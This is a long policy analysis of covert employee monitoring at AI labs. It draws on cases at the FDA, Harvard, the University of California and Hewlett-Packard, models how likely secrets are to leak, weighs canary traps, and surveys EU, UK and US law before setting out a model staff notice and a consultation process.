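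The contractors started with one page of search terms, such as "colonography" and the letter K followed by digits, which is how the FDA numbers certain device applications. But Spector captured everything on the screen because it could not record only the relevant material, and staff then searched tens of thousands of images by hand. The images included messages to the scientists' lawyers, to congressional staff and to the Office of Special Counsel, as well as drafts of whistleblower complaints. An interim report in June 2010 listed a member of Congress among its "ancillary" subjects.

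From the monitoring, the FDA concluded that employees had sent companies' confidential information outside the agency, and it apologised to several manufacturers. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed that the original concern was reasonable. But according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, the FDA never identified who had leaked to the newspapers. Managers had tried to explain a past leak by recording what the scientists did next. The contractor argued in its defence that private webmail leaves few traces, so nobody could recover the earlier messages. The FDA got its best lead from a much narrower check in October 2009, when it looked up who had opened the leaked files in its document system. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that the only person who had opened them without a valid reason was the scientist the FDA later monitored first.

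The FDA put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his appointment expire. Three of the other four also lost their posts, although the agency later reappointed one temporarily. In January 2012, 21 months after the monitoring began, Smith and several colleagues sued, and the surveillance became public. In May, a contractor hired to print the surveillance records from the leak inquiry put about 80,000 pages of them, including confidential FDA documents, on a public website, where they stayed for six days.

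Politicians disagreed about how serious the abuse was. Government Executive's *FDA on Defensive for Snooping on Employees' Computers* (2014) reports that Representative Elijah Cummings, a Democrat, criticised Republicans for rushing out their report and pointed out that the inspector general had found no evidence of retaliation. The inspector general's review team also found no evidence that the FDA had aimed the software at messages to Congress or the press, and concluded that it captured those messages because it captured everything.

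The FDA had warned the scientists that it could monitor them, but the monitoring was still covert because the FDA concealed what kind it was. Each time they logged on, they had to click "OK" on a notice that denied them any right to privacy and allowed the FDA to monitor anything on its systems. The notice may matter in court, but nobody reading it would have expected the FDA to take a picture of their screen every few seconds.

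### Harvard's search of resident deans' email

In the summer of 2012, Harvard was investigating as many as 125 undergraduates over a take-home exam. On 16 August Jay Ellison, secretary of the board handling the cases, emailed guidance to the 17 resident deans, who advise students and sit on the board. Two weeks later the student newspaper had the text of the email. At a meeting on 4 September, Ellison and Evelynn Hammonds, the dean of Harvard College, asked the resident deans how it had leaked. Nobody offered any information. After more leaks, senior administrators agreed on 12 September to search the deans' email.

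Keating and Marx (2013) reconstructed the next three days for the university's governing body in *Report to the Subcommittee of the Harvard Corporation on Email Searches*. Harvard's technicians asked the company that hosted most of the deans' work accounts to search its delivery logs for the email's subject line. These logs show who sent a message to whom and when, but not its content. By 3:36 the next morning, the company had found that one dean had forwarded the email to a student within ten minutes of receiving it.

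Administrators confronted that dean on 14 September. The dean admitted forwarding the email and, after checking, reported also sending it to a second student, whom the log search had missed. Hammonds then approved further searches, including one of the dean's personal Harvard account. Keating and Marx found no evidence that anyone read the content of the messages found in these searches. Ellison had asked the technicians to search his own accounts in the same way, so that he could tell the deans he was holding them to the same standard as himself.

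This was a far better investigation than the FDA's. It concerned one email, relied mainly on existing records and took three days. The company kept its logs for only a month, so the evidence might have been lost if administrators had spent a few more days asking for information before searching. The leak was less sinister than they had feared. The dean had been advising two athletes on their eligibility to play, and the searches found no sign that the dean had sent the email to a reporter.

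Harvard could probably have told all 17 deans about the search after the first day with little risk. The deans couldn't alter logs held by an outside company, and once Harvard had their mailboxes copied, deleting messages wouldn't have destroyed the evidence.

The searches at Harvard stayed secret for six months, until the Boston Globe reported them on 9 March 2013, according to The Harvard Crimson. Hammonds and Michael Smith, dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, then told the faculty that technicians had searched only subject lines and only work accounts. Both claims were wrong, and The Harvard Crimson reported that the deans had to withdraw them at a faculty meeting. Secrecy was partly to blame. Keating and Marx say that Smith did not know about the last searches when he made the joint statement. Harvard's president learned of the searches only that March.

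Hammonds later announced that she would resign as dean and denied that anyone had asked her to. FIRE, a campus free-speech group, called the Keating report uncritical of the administrators. Harvard Magazine also pointed out that, to find one email, the technicians and the hosting company had scanned the logs of about 14,000 accounts on one system and 17,000 on another, and that Keating did not know whose accounts they were. The university had no adequate policy on such searches. It adopted interim rules that summer, according to Harvard Magazine's *Faust sets Harvard e-mail search guidelines* (2013).

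### The University of California's network monitoring

In July 2015 the University of California announced a cyber attack on its Los Angeles campus. It notified 4.5 million patients and soon faced 17 lawsuits. The office of its president, Janet Napolitano, hired an outside company to monitor network traffic at every campus from about August.

*UCOP Ordered Spyware Installed on UC Data Networks* (2016), a post on the faculty blog Remaking the University, reproduces emails in which professors on a Berkeley computing committee described the equipment. They wrote that it could capture all traffic entering or leaving the campus and store more than 30 days of it. It sent some data to the president's office and the company, but the professors did not know which data. Berkeley's technical staff had objected to the equipment, and the president's office had required them to keep it secret for months.

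Rachael Nava, the university's chief operating officer, gave a milder account. She wrote that analysts typically looked for known signs of attack and, where appropriate, began with automated checks, reading messages only if they couldn't resolve an alert otherwise. University policy forbade using the data for anything but security. Both accounts could be right, since the professors described what the equipment could do and Nava described how the university meant to use it. But she conceded in a footnote to her letter that university policy did not require the step-by-step review, and the professors had no way to check that it happened.

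Several professors heard about the monitoring on 7 December. Two weeks later the university's chief information officer told them it would remove the equipment from Berkeley and disclose what it had done. On 12 January 2016 the committee learned that the president's office had decided to do neither. Eleven senior professors then signed a letter to the New York Times. They had agreed that only tenured faculty should sign, to protect technical staff and junior colleagues.

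Nava replied with a letter marked confidential, then reissued it the next day without the marking after recipients asked why they had to keep it secret. According to Reichman's *Privacy, Data Security, and Governance in the University of California* (2016), the San Francisco Chronicle broke the story at the end of January. On 1 February, less than two weeks after the university had tried to restrict the letter to a few people, the chancellor of the Santa Barbara campus sent his faculty a version addressed to professors throughout the university (Yang and Nava, 2016).

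Napolitano (2016), in *Letter from President Napolitano to UC Chancellors*, gave two reasons for withholding information: the university was defending the lawsuits, and details of its network security would help attackers. The second is a good reason to conceal how the monitoring equipment was configured, but a poor one for concealing that it existed. Napolitano pointed out that when the university announced the attack, it said publicly that it was hiring a security firm to monitor its network. Attackers could read that announcement, so forbidding Berkeley's technicians to tell professors about the equipment could achieve little.

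The faculty's response suggests that secrecy did more harm than the monitoring. The Senate Source's *Senate Responds to Cybersecurity Concerns* (2016) reports that a computing committee of the Academic Senate, which represents faculty across the university, received a detailed briefing on 1 February. The committee then endorsed the university's efforts to detect attacks and found "no reason to distrust" its officials, but said they should have consulted faculty from the start. Jim Chalfant, the Senate's vice chair, said the lack of faculty input "just creates suspicion". The university then gave faculty more seats on its cyber-risk committee. People who had objected to secret monitoring accepted much the same monitoring after someone explained it to them. However, nobody measured trust before and after, and the committee was probably calmer than the professors who wrote to the newspaper.

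### Hewlett-Packard's leak inquiry

In 2006 Hewlett-Packard's chairman, Patricia Dunn, was trying to find out which director was talking to journalists. Investigators working for the company obtained the phone records of directors and reporters by impersonating them, and identified a director, George Keyworth, as a source. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest and pressed the company to disclose why. Hewlett-Packard described the inquiry in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission that September, and Dunn resigned from the board the same month. The case suggests that finding the leaker won't excuse the method, though it is weak evidence about research culture because the targets were directors and reporters rather than researchers.

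### How secret monitoring comes out

Covert monitoring needs technical staff to install and run it, and some of them may object. Berkeley's technical staff did, although the professors' emails don't show who first told them about the monitoring. At an AI lab, the people who maintain laptops and networks work alongside the researchers and may be monitored in the same way. Using an outside contractor avoids that problem but involves people the lab doesn't supervise.

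Using evidence also tends to reveal how it was obtained. Harvard's administrators told the dean that a log search had found the forwarded email, so at least one person outside the inquiry then knew about the search. An organisation that dismisses someone based on hidden recordings will probably be asked how it knew, and a lawsuit may force it to answer. If it never uses the recordings, it gains little from making them.

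Accidental disclosures are harder to plan for. The FDA's records passed through several hands before a contractor put them online, and nobody had marked them as confidential. Covert monitoring creates a second copy of an organisation's most sensitive material, often held by people who don't know what it is. In these cases, journalists usually publicised what an insider, a lawsuit or a contractor had already revealed.

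### How likely discovery is

These four cases can't show how often covert monitoring becomes public, because nobody could have written about them if they had stayed secret. Estimating that rate would require a list of covert programmes that includes the ones still hidden.

A simple formula can at least show what the answer depends on. If *n* people know a secret, and each has the same independent chance *p* of disclosing it in a year, the probability that it comes out within *t* years is

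1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one person keeps quiet for one year, and *nt* is the number of person-years of silence required. If twelve people know for three years, *nt* is 36. Twelve is a realistic number, since the two official reports on the FDA identify at least eleven people at the agency and its contractor who knew about the monitoring, not counting the inspector general's staff.

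| Who knows, and for how long | Person-years | Chance of disclosure if *p* is 1% | Chance of disclosure if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people for three months | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 12 people for three years | 36 | 30% | 84% |
| 12 people for three years, with 4 leaving and being replaced each year | 48 | 38% | 91% |

The last row matters at AI labs because staff change jobs often. People who leave still know the secret and may join a competitor.

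The formula is accurate only if each person decides independently, which is rarely true. Colleagues on a security team may all be strongly loyal or share the same doubts. In the extreme case where all twelve always make the same choice, they count as one person, and at 5% a year the chance over three years falls from 84% to 14%. The yearly chance can also jump for everyone at once, for example after the lab uses the monitoring to dismiss someone popular.

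Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated), and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He wanted to show that huge plots, such as a faked moon landing, could not stay hidden for long. His estimates ranged from 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year. Even at the highest estimate, a secret kept by twelve people has less than a 1% chance of being exposed over three years.

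That is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that covert monitoring tends to come out, because Grimes deliberately made his estimates low by counting everyone who might have known. For the surveillance programme he counted all 30,000 NSA staff. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, his method gives about 0.4% per person a year, and the three-year chance for twelve people rises to about 15%. His method assumes that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by the time the secret came out, and the same assumption gives about 3.5% for the FDA. All these estimates come from secrets that came out, so they still have the original problem.

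Grimes also treats *p* as constant, and kept that assumption when he reused the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses, suggests why *p* may vary. People are more likely to reveal a secret when they risk little and gain a lot by doing so. An AI engineer who exposed hidden monitoring could probably find another job quickly, and many colleagues would be grateful, whereas an intelligence officer who reveals a state secret risks prison. So *p* should be higher at a lab than at the NSA, though nobody has measured it.

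It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that covert monitoring tends to be discovered when a programme lasts years and involves a dozen people. A lab can decide without an exact figure, because even a 30% chance that researchers will learn their employer has been secretly recording them is a serious risk to take for a programme that deters nobody.

### Canary traps

A canary trap identifies a leaker by giving each recipient of a document a slightly different version. If one version appears in a newspaper or at a competitor, the lab knows whose copy it was. Two possible wordings at each of eight places give 256 versions, enough for all 150 people with access to the restricted repository. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list canary traps at level 4 of their scheme and describe them as "deliberate misinformation".

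A planted false detail can do great harm in research records, even though it may do none in an executive's memo about office space. Suppose a lab plants a wrong learning rate (a setting that controls how quickly a model changes during training) in one researcher's copy of an experiment log. She may spend a week of expensive computing time trying to reproduce a result that never happened. She may pass the number to a colleague, or an AI assistant may retrieve it for another team. If the planted figure is about how often a model behaves dangerously, someone may rely on it to decide whether to release the model.

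The damage would continue after the lab removed the false entries. Science already produces wrong numbers by accident, and once researchers knew that security staff had planted one deliberately, they could suspect every surprising result.

A trap also identifies the copy that leaked, but not necessarily the person who leaked it, so a match is only a reason to investigate. At Harvard, a marked email would have pointed to the dean who forwarded it to two students to help them. If an intruder takes over an account, its innocent owner will likewise look guilty.

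A lab can trace documents without putting anything false in them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include document watermarking at level 3 and, separately, "data access fingerprinting" at level 4. A lab can also make each copy identifiable by varying the layout or choosing between two equally accurate phrases. If a lab uses false details, it should confine them to administrative documents that nobody will rely on, and have a senior researcher approve and record each one. It should keep them out of code, experimental data, evaluation results and safety reports, and make sure staff know this.

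### Keeping an investigation quiet without a secret programme

A lab can publish its rules for investigations, including the kinds of surveillance they allow, while keeping each investigation confidential. This avoids warning a thief who is under investigation, and honest researchers won't later discover a kind of surveillance they had never heard of.

This works only if the rules limit what investigators do. Before they start, they should write down the event they are investigating, such as the copying of a particular file. The FDA began with one scientist and one leak, then extended the monitoring to four colleagues, partly because of whom he had been emailing. Under a stricter rule, investigators would need evidence of each additional person's own connection to the event before monitoring them.

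One named person outside the security team should approve the investigation in writing, after taking legal advice. This would prevent the confusion at the FDA, where each official involved thought someone else had decided. The FDA's 2013 interim policy allows only three senior officials to authorise monitoring and requires them to keep it narrow in time and scope. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform did not think senior approval was enough, because investigators could still capture and read messages to Congress. The rules must therefore also bar investigators from capturing or reading some communications, regardless of who approves the monitoring.

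Investigators should begin with records the lab already keeps. The FDA's check of who had opened the files and Harvard's search of its delivery logs both produced a lead quickly without recording anything new. If existing records can't settle a serious suspicion, the lab may need to record activity live, which should require a second approval. The camera at OpenAI recorded one room for a few days to answer one question, while Spector recorded everything the scientists did on their computers, in one case for well over a year.

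Monitoring should stay covert only as long as necessary, which is usually until investigators have copied the relevant records. At Harvard, that took days at most. Investigators can then talk to the person, who may explain the event or, like the Harvard dean, tell them something that wasn't in the logs. Approval for secrecy should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless investigators can show why talking to the person would still endanger evidence. A suspected foreign intelligence operation might justify several extensions, but a missing memo probably wouldn't justify any.

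The lab should also tell as few people as possible and keep a list of who they are. Four people on a three-month inquiry are far more likely to keep it confidential than twelve people running a permanent programme (see table). If the inquiry became known, it would also do less damage than a permanent programme, because staff would learn only that the lab had followed rules they had already read.

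An investigator will eventually want to use a method that the published rules don't mention. The lab can add the method to the rules for future cases, or take the present case to the police, who can ask a court for permission. If the lab uses the method in the present case anyway, it is monitoring covertly again.

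## Telling staff what is monitored

Published rules help researchers only if they are specific. Many workers know that their employer monitors them, but not how much or what it does with the data, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A researcher in that position can't tell whether the lab records her downloads or reads her arguments on Slack, and may behave as if it does both. A lab can describe most of its monitoring to staff and hold back the few details that would help a thief.

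### What to publish and what to keep back

A notice to staff should explain the purpose of the monitoring, which systems it covers, what kinds of data it collects, how long the lab keeps the data, who may see it and what happens after an alert. To decide whether to publish a detail, the lab can ask what a thief would learn from it.

| Detail | What a thief would learn | Publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nothing useful | Yes |
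| Systems covered | That using them leaves a record, which most people would assume | Yes, by category |
| Kinds of data | Whether the lab records events, content or both | Yes |
| Retention | How long a record lasts | Yes |
| Who may look | Which team does the work | Yes, by role |
| What follows an alert | That someone may ask him about it | Yes |
| Alert thresholds | How much activity goes unreviewed | No |
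| Exact detection rules | Which combinations of events raise an alert | No |
| Live cases | Whether he is a suspect | No |

Knowing that the lab logs access to its model weights doesn't help a thief much, because he still has to take them from where they are stored. Knowing how many files trigger an alert would help him more. An honest researcher loses little by not knowing that number, provided she knows that a reviewer will normally ask her about any alert she triggers.

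The list of monitored systems is the hardest item to publish, because a careful reader can work out which systems are not monitored. The lab can limit this by naming categories, such as "restricted repositories", and leaving out individual servers, software products and unfixed faults. But keeping potential thieves uncertain doesn't justify concealing a whole kind of monitoring, as the FDA did with its screenshots.

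Google has disclosed far more about Facade, its software for detecting insider threats, than a staff notice would need to. It evidently thought the details it published would be of little use to attackers, though outsiders can't check whether it was right.

### Whether disclosure helps thieves

Disclosure probably does help some thieves, because a careful one may look for another way to get what he wants. The lab has to weigh those thieves against the people who give up. Suppose hidden logging deters nobody and catches a share *h* of thefts. Disclosed logging deters a share *d* of would-be thieves and catches a share *k* of the thefts that still happen. Disclosure leaves fewer undetected thefts if

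(1 − *d*)(1 − *k*) < 1 − *h*

If ten people try to steal from a lab and hidden logging catches 60% of thefts, the lab misses four. If disclosure deters four of the ten and the lab catches only half of the other six, it misses three. At that level of deterrence, disclosure does better as long as the lab catches more than a third of the remaining thefts. If disclosure deterred only 22%, the proportion by which theft fell in the restaurants, the lab would have to catch about 49% of the rest to match hidden logging.

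Nobody has measured *d* or *k* at an AI lab, so the formula can't settle the argument. It also undervalues deterrence, because a lab that catches someone after he has passed on a training method can't get the method back. And hidden logging keeps its advantage only until staff find out about it.

### Europe

European law leaves employers much less choice about telling staff. In the leading case, a private company in Romania dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu after monitoring and reading his electronic messages. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour by eleven votes to six (*Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017). It said that Romania's courts had failed to establish whether the company had warned him beforehand (*Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania*, 2017).

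The judgment gave national courts six factors for deciding whether monitoring is proportionate, and Inside Privacy's *New ruling in European employee monitoring case* stresses that prior notice matters most when an employer reads content. In summary, the factors are:

- whether the employer told the employee clearly and in advance about the possibility and nature of the monitoring
- how far it intruded, including whether it covered content, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
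- whether the employer had a legitimate reason, which must be weightier for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- how the employer used the results and what happened to the employee
- what safeguards the employee had, especially against an employer reading messages without warning

Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) points out that even a lawful policy and prior notice do not make disproportionate monitoring lawful.

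The European Court of Human Rights allowed a narrow exception to prior notice in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket that suspected its staff of large thefts had filmed them with hidden cameras and dismissed those involved. Spanish law required employers to tell people about video surveillance, but the court found a "weighty justification" for the secrecy and took into account that the employees had not used the data-protection remedies open to them, according to CGLJ's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees’ Privacy*.

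The surveillance was also limited. According to Birketts' *Covert monitoring*, the cameras covered a public area for ten days, and only the manager, a company lawyer and a union representative saw the recordings before disciplinary proceedings began. Wolters Kluwer's *Video surveillance at work* quotes the court's refusal to accept that "the slightest suspicion" could justify hidden cameras. The ruling supports a confidential investigation like the one that put a camera in OpenAI's conference room, although a camera is harder to justify in a private room than on a shop floor. It does not support secretly monitoring a whole staff indefinitely.

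In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that identifies an employee. Article 13 requires employers to tell staff why they collect the data, on what legal basis, how long they will keep it and who will receive it. Article 5 restricts reuse for other purposes, so a lab that logs access for security can't simply pass the logs to managers to measure productivity. Article 35 requires a written assessment before high-risk processing, which may include systematic monitoring of staff. Because employees are rarely free to refuse, employers can seldom rely on consent and usually have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

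Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it may not cover software that scores the tone of written messages.

The Act also classes as high-risk any AI system intended for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. Behaviour analytics might count, particularly if its scores affect people's jobs. Employers will have to inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system. The high-risk duties for workplace systems start on 2 December 2027, under the changes described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mondaq's *Key Provisions Of The Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2026) gives 2 August 2026, the start date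 before the EU postponed the duties in July.

In Germany, a lab may need to get agreement to monitoring as well as give notice of it. If staff have elected a works council to represent them, the lab can't lawfully introduce a monitoring system without involving the council. Section 87(1), number 6, of the Works Constitution Act gives the council an equal say over technical equipment designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German labour courts apply this to equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers an access log with names in it. If the lab and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

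### The United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The ICO (2023) requires employers to have a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means, explain the monitoring clearly, and give workers their own data on request. Employers should also ask workers for their views beforehand or record why they didn't, according to the law firm Wiggin.

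The ICO accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, and only after a written impact assessment. BCLP's *Watching employers watching their workers* explains that the ICO suggests employers say in their policies when they might use covert monitoring, so that staff have at least general notice. This approach is close to publishing the rules for investigations while keeping each case confidential. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* gives an example a lab could follow. A recruitment agency suspects staff of passing commercial secrets to a competitor, so it uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects before deciding whom to monitor further.

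These rules may change. The government consulted on workplace monitoring from 8 July to 30 September 2026. *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the UK was still considering the future of monitoring tools on 3 December. The ICO is updating its guidance but probably won't drop its advice to use the least intrusive means, according to National Law Review's *UK Government Issues Consultation on “Workplace Monitoring Technologies”* (2026). Since 5 February, UK employers have had more freedom than EU employers to automate decisions about staff. Since 19 June, staff have had a right to complain directly to their employer about misuse of their data.

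### The United States

American law depends more on consent and on the state where someone works. Federal wiretap law (18 U.S.C. § 2511) generally forbids intercepting the contents of a communication unless one party has consented. Logging file access doesn't intercept messages, so this law matters mainly to labs that record calls or capture messages as staff send them.

A vague warning may not be enough to show that staff consented to monitoring, though employers often argue that accepting a policy counts as consent. In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), a federal appeals court held that an employee of an Arkansas shop had not consented when the owners recorded 22 hours of her phone calls. They suspected her of involvement in a burglary, but had told her only that they might monitor calls to cut down on personal use. California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree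 before anyone records it, and a researcher who signs a policy can't consent on behalf of the friend she is talking to.

#### State notice laws

Section 52-C*2 of New York's Civil Rights Law requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. The notice must state that any calls, email and internet use may be monitored "at any and all times and by any lawful means". The maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third.

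Connecticut has required more detail since 1 October 2026. Employers must identify the types of monitoring and the places on their premises where it may happen, according to Sheppard's *Connecticut Expands Employee Electronic Monitoring Notice Requirements* (2026). They may monitor without notice if they have reasonable grounds to suspect certain kinds of misconduct and the monitoring may produce evidence of it. They must tell new employees in plain language which kinds of misconduct this exception covers.

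Maine requires employers to tell applicants about electronic monitoring at interview and to notify affected staff every year. The law is now in force under either of the start dates reported. *Maine Enacts Law Requiring Employers to Notify Employees About Surveillance Tools* (National Law Review, 2026) says it took effect in January, while *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States In Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring* (Littler, 2026) says summer.

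#### Collective activity

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union, though it excludes supervisors. Under *Stericycle*, a 2023 decision, a workplace rule is presumptively unlawful if it has a reasonable tendency to deter employees from using these rights. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a substantial interest that a narrower rule could not serve. A notice that the employer monitors everything is probably harder to defend under this test than one limited to a few systems.

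*Stericycle* may not last. Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board To Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (2026) reports that the labour board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked the board to overturn it in August 2026. Jackson Lewis' *Top Five Labor Law Developments For September 2026* (2026) reports that the board restored an older standard on employees' misconduct during protected activity that September. Without *Stericycle*, the Act would still protect two researchers who complain together about their hours, and separate laws protect whistleblowers.

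#### California's 2026 laws

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed three laws on workplace monitoring and automated decisions. AB 1331 covers only surveillance in bathrooms, so the other two matter more to an insider risk programme.

From 1 January 2027, AB 1883 will forbid employers to use AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban as covering predictions from biometric data, but the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) does not limit it to such data. The text also defines surveillance tools to include systems that collect communications. The ban therefore seems to cover software that reads Slack messages for signs of anger or disengagement, which the EU ban may not.

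An exception allows tools used "to ensure safety", and National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) calls its scope an important open question. A lab might argue that catching a saboteur counts as ensuring safety, but building a programme on that argument would be unwise.

Lawyers also disagree about who can enforce AB 1883. National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* (2026) says employees can sue, while National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026) says they can't, though they may be able to claim penalties on the state's behalf. The text of AB 1883 gives enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, but also says an employee may recover a penalty.

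SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027, covers software whose scores or recommendations help employers make decisions about people. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely because of such a score. An employer that relies mainly on a score must have a person corroborate it, tell the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data about them that the software used. The law excludes access-management tools, but it probably covers behaviour analytics if the alerts contribute to a dismissal.

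The law doesn't expressly require an employer to reveal alert thresholds, so a lab could keep them restricted. Under the same law, once someone shows that an employer used such software in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely mainly on the score or that it followed the rules. Investigators should therefore record the other evidence they rely on during a case.

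### A model notice

The following notice is for an imaginary lab called Larch AI, whose programme follows the recommendations in the earlier sections.

> At Larch AI, we monitor some company systems to stop people from stealing or tampering with our models and most valuable research. We don't use these records to judge how hard anyone works. We log access to the model weight store and the restricted repositories, including copying and changes to permissions. Each entry shows the account, file, action and time. The logs cover everyone, including executives, and if an AI agent acts for you, its activity appears under your name. We also record large transfers out of the company. Software scans outgoing files for protected material, and reviewers see only the files that match. We keep access logs for two years and transfer records for one. Four reviewers on the insider risk team can search the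 records. They must give a reason for each search, and someone outside the team checks those reasons. Managers have no access. When software alerts us to unusual access, a reviewer first looks at the alert without seeing your name. If the explanation isn't obvious, we will normally ask you. We never discipline anyone because of an alert alone, and if we dismiss an alert about you, we delete your name from it after three months. In routine monitoring, we don't read your messages, record your screen, or score your mood or tone. We never use your nationality as a reason to investigate you. If we have specific evidence of serious wrongdoing, we may examine a person's records, including messages on company systems, without telling them at first. Someone outside the security team must approve this in writing for up to 30 days at a time. Our investigation policy lists every method we may use, but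 we don't publish alert thresholds, exact detection rules or details of open cases. You can ask the privacy officer for the data we hold about you, or complain about how we use it, though we may withhold data that would expose an open case. You can still discuss working conditions with colleagues and report safety concerns to regulators. We will tell you before we introduce a new kind of monitoring.

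Many employers use a single sentence instead: "All activity on company systems may be monitored." That may come close to satisfying New York's rule, but a researcher can't learn from it whether her manager sees her downloads, whether anyone reads her messages, or what will happen if she copies forty files at the end of a project. It also deters theft less, because a warning that covers everything gives a would-be thief no reason to think the lab watches the weight store especially closely.

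Lawyers have a reason to prefer the short version, since an employer that reserves the right to do anything makes almost no promises it could break. In the Larch notice, the lab makes promises it has to keep. If a security engineer switches on screen recording, the notice becomes false that day, and the lab may face complaints from staff and regulators. Someone therefore has to check the notice against the actual settings, perhaps every three months and before each new tool goes live.

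A lab in New York can put the state's required wording at the top of the notice, with a line for the employee's acknowledgement, and a specific description of its monitoring underneath. Offices elsewhere would need to add other details, such as where monitoring takes place if they are in Connecticut, or the legal basis for processing each kind of data if the GDPR applies. Before sending the notice out, the lab could have ten researchers read it, then ask them whether the lab reads their direct messages and who can see their downloads. If their answers differ, the notice needs rewriting.

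## Agreeing the programme with research leaders

A lab should involve research leaders before it makes the decisions described in a staff notice like Larch AI's, while the security team can still change its plans. Research leaders know which controls would interrupt an experiment, and their teams will ask them whether the new rules are reasonable. After the scandals over their secret searches, Harvard and the University of California tried to give researchers a say in the rules. Harvard spent about a year agreeing a policy that it still uses. The University of California set up joint committees, but in 2024 its president ordered new monitoring software before most of the faculty had heard of the plan.

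### California's second dispute over monitoring

According to the University of California's *Shared Governance*, faculty gained seats on the cyber-risk committee after the first dispute, and the committee was supposed to contact faculty representatives early about significant changes. On 26 February 2024, the university's president, Michael Drake, gave every campus until 28 May 2025 to install endpoint detection and response software, which checks individual computers for signs of an attack. A campus that missed any of his targets would pay 15% more for cyber insurance, and heads of non-compliant units would need their chancellor's approval for a merit pay rise.

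The Academic Senate's computing committee learned of the letter weeks later through rumours from IT staff. In *Information Security Investment Plans*, Steintrager (2024) complained to Drake on the Senate's behalf and attached the committee's objections, many of which were practical. Some scientific instruments depend on old computers that might not run the software, and many professors own their work laptops. A professor with an outside grant might count as the head of a unit, so the rule on pay could discourage people from applying for grants. A few research leaders could have pointed out most of these problems in an afternoon.

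According to the UC Academic Senate (2024), the administration hurried to keep the Regents, the university's governing board, from taking over, and had too little time to involve the Senate properly. The Senate later reported that most faculty still had not heard of the order by that December.

In June 2025 the assembly of the University of California's Academic Senate voted 27 to 6, with 14 abstentions, for a resolution against the monitoring software Trellix (*Assembly Resolution on Use of Trellix and Similar Monitoring Software* (2025)). Williams (2025), the university's chief information officer, replied that the president remained committed to installing it everywhere, and that it did not monitor academic work or personal messages for any purpose except security. That October the American Association of University Professors was still urging the university to stop (AAUP (2025)).

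The rollout went ahead despite the objections, and by October campuses were reporting more than 90% compliance with the security requirements, according to the UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). Santa Cruz, which had consulted faculty from the start and granted exceptions to people who needed them, had a relatively smooth rollout, according to the same minutes. This is only weak evidence that consultation helped, because it comes from a short report by the campus's own representative, and Merced also had a smoother rollout than other campuses, for reasons not given in the minutes.

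The software was mainly meant to stop outside attackers, so the dispute is better evidence about consultation than about insider risk. By April 2026 every location had a way to apply for an exception, and the university had negotiated privacy assurances with its new suppliers (UC Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026)). The computing committee had asked for exceptions for older systems two years earlier.

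### How the negotiation could work

Larch's security team could begin by explaining the threats it worries about and the control it proposes for each. Real incidents are more useful than general warnings. A research lead who learns how Ding copied Google's documents can judge whether the same method would work on her team's files.

The research leads then describe the work that each control would slow down. They need to be specific, because the security team can't do much with a complaint that a control will "harm collaboration". If a lead explains that engineers tracing a failed training run at night open about thirty files belonging to other teams, the security team can design the control to allow for that.

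Next, security and research separately rank the lab's assets by how much harm their loss would do, and compare the lists. Suppose both put model weights first and the repository of training methods second, but security ranks the company chat third and research ranks it last. Security is worried about the methods people discuss there, while research thinks most of the chat is worthless to a competitor and that people would stop arguing in it if analysts were reading. Both could be right, in which case Larch can move discussion of its most valuable methods into a few restricted channels and leave the rest of the chat unmonitored.

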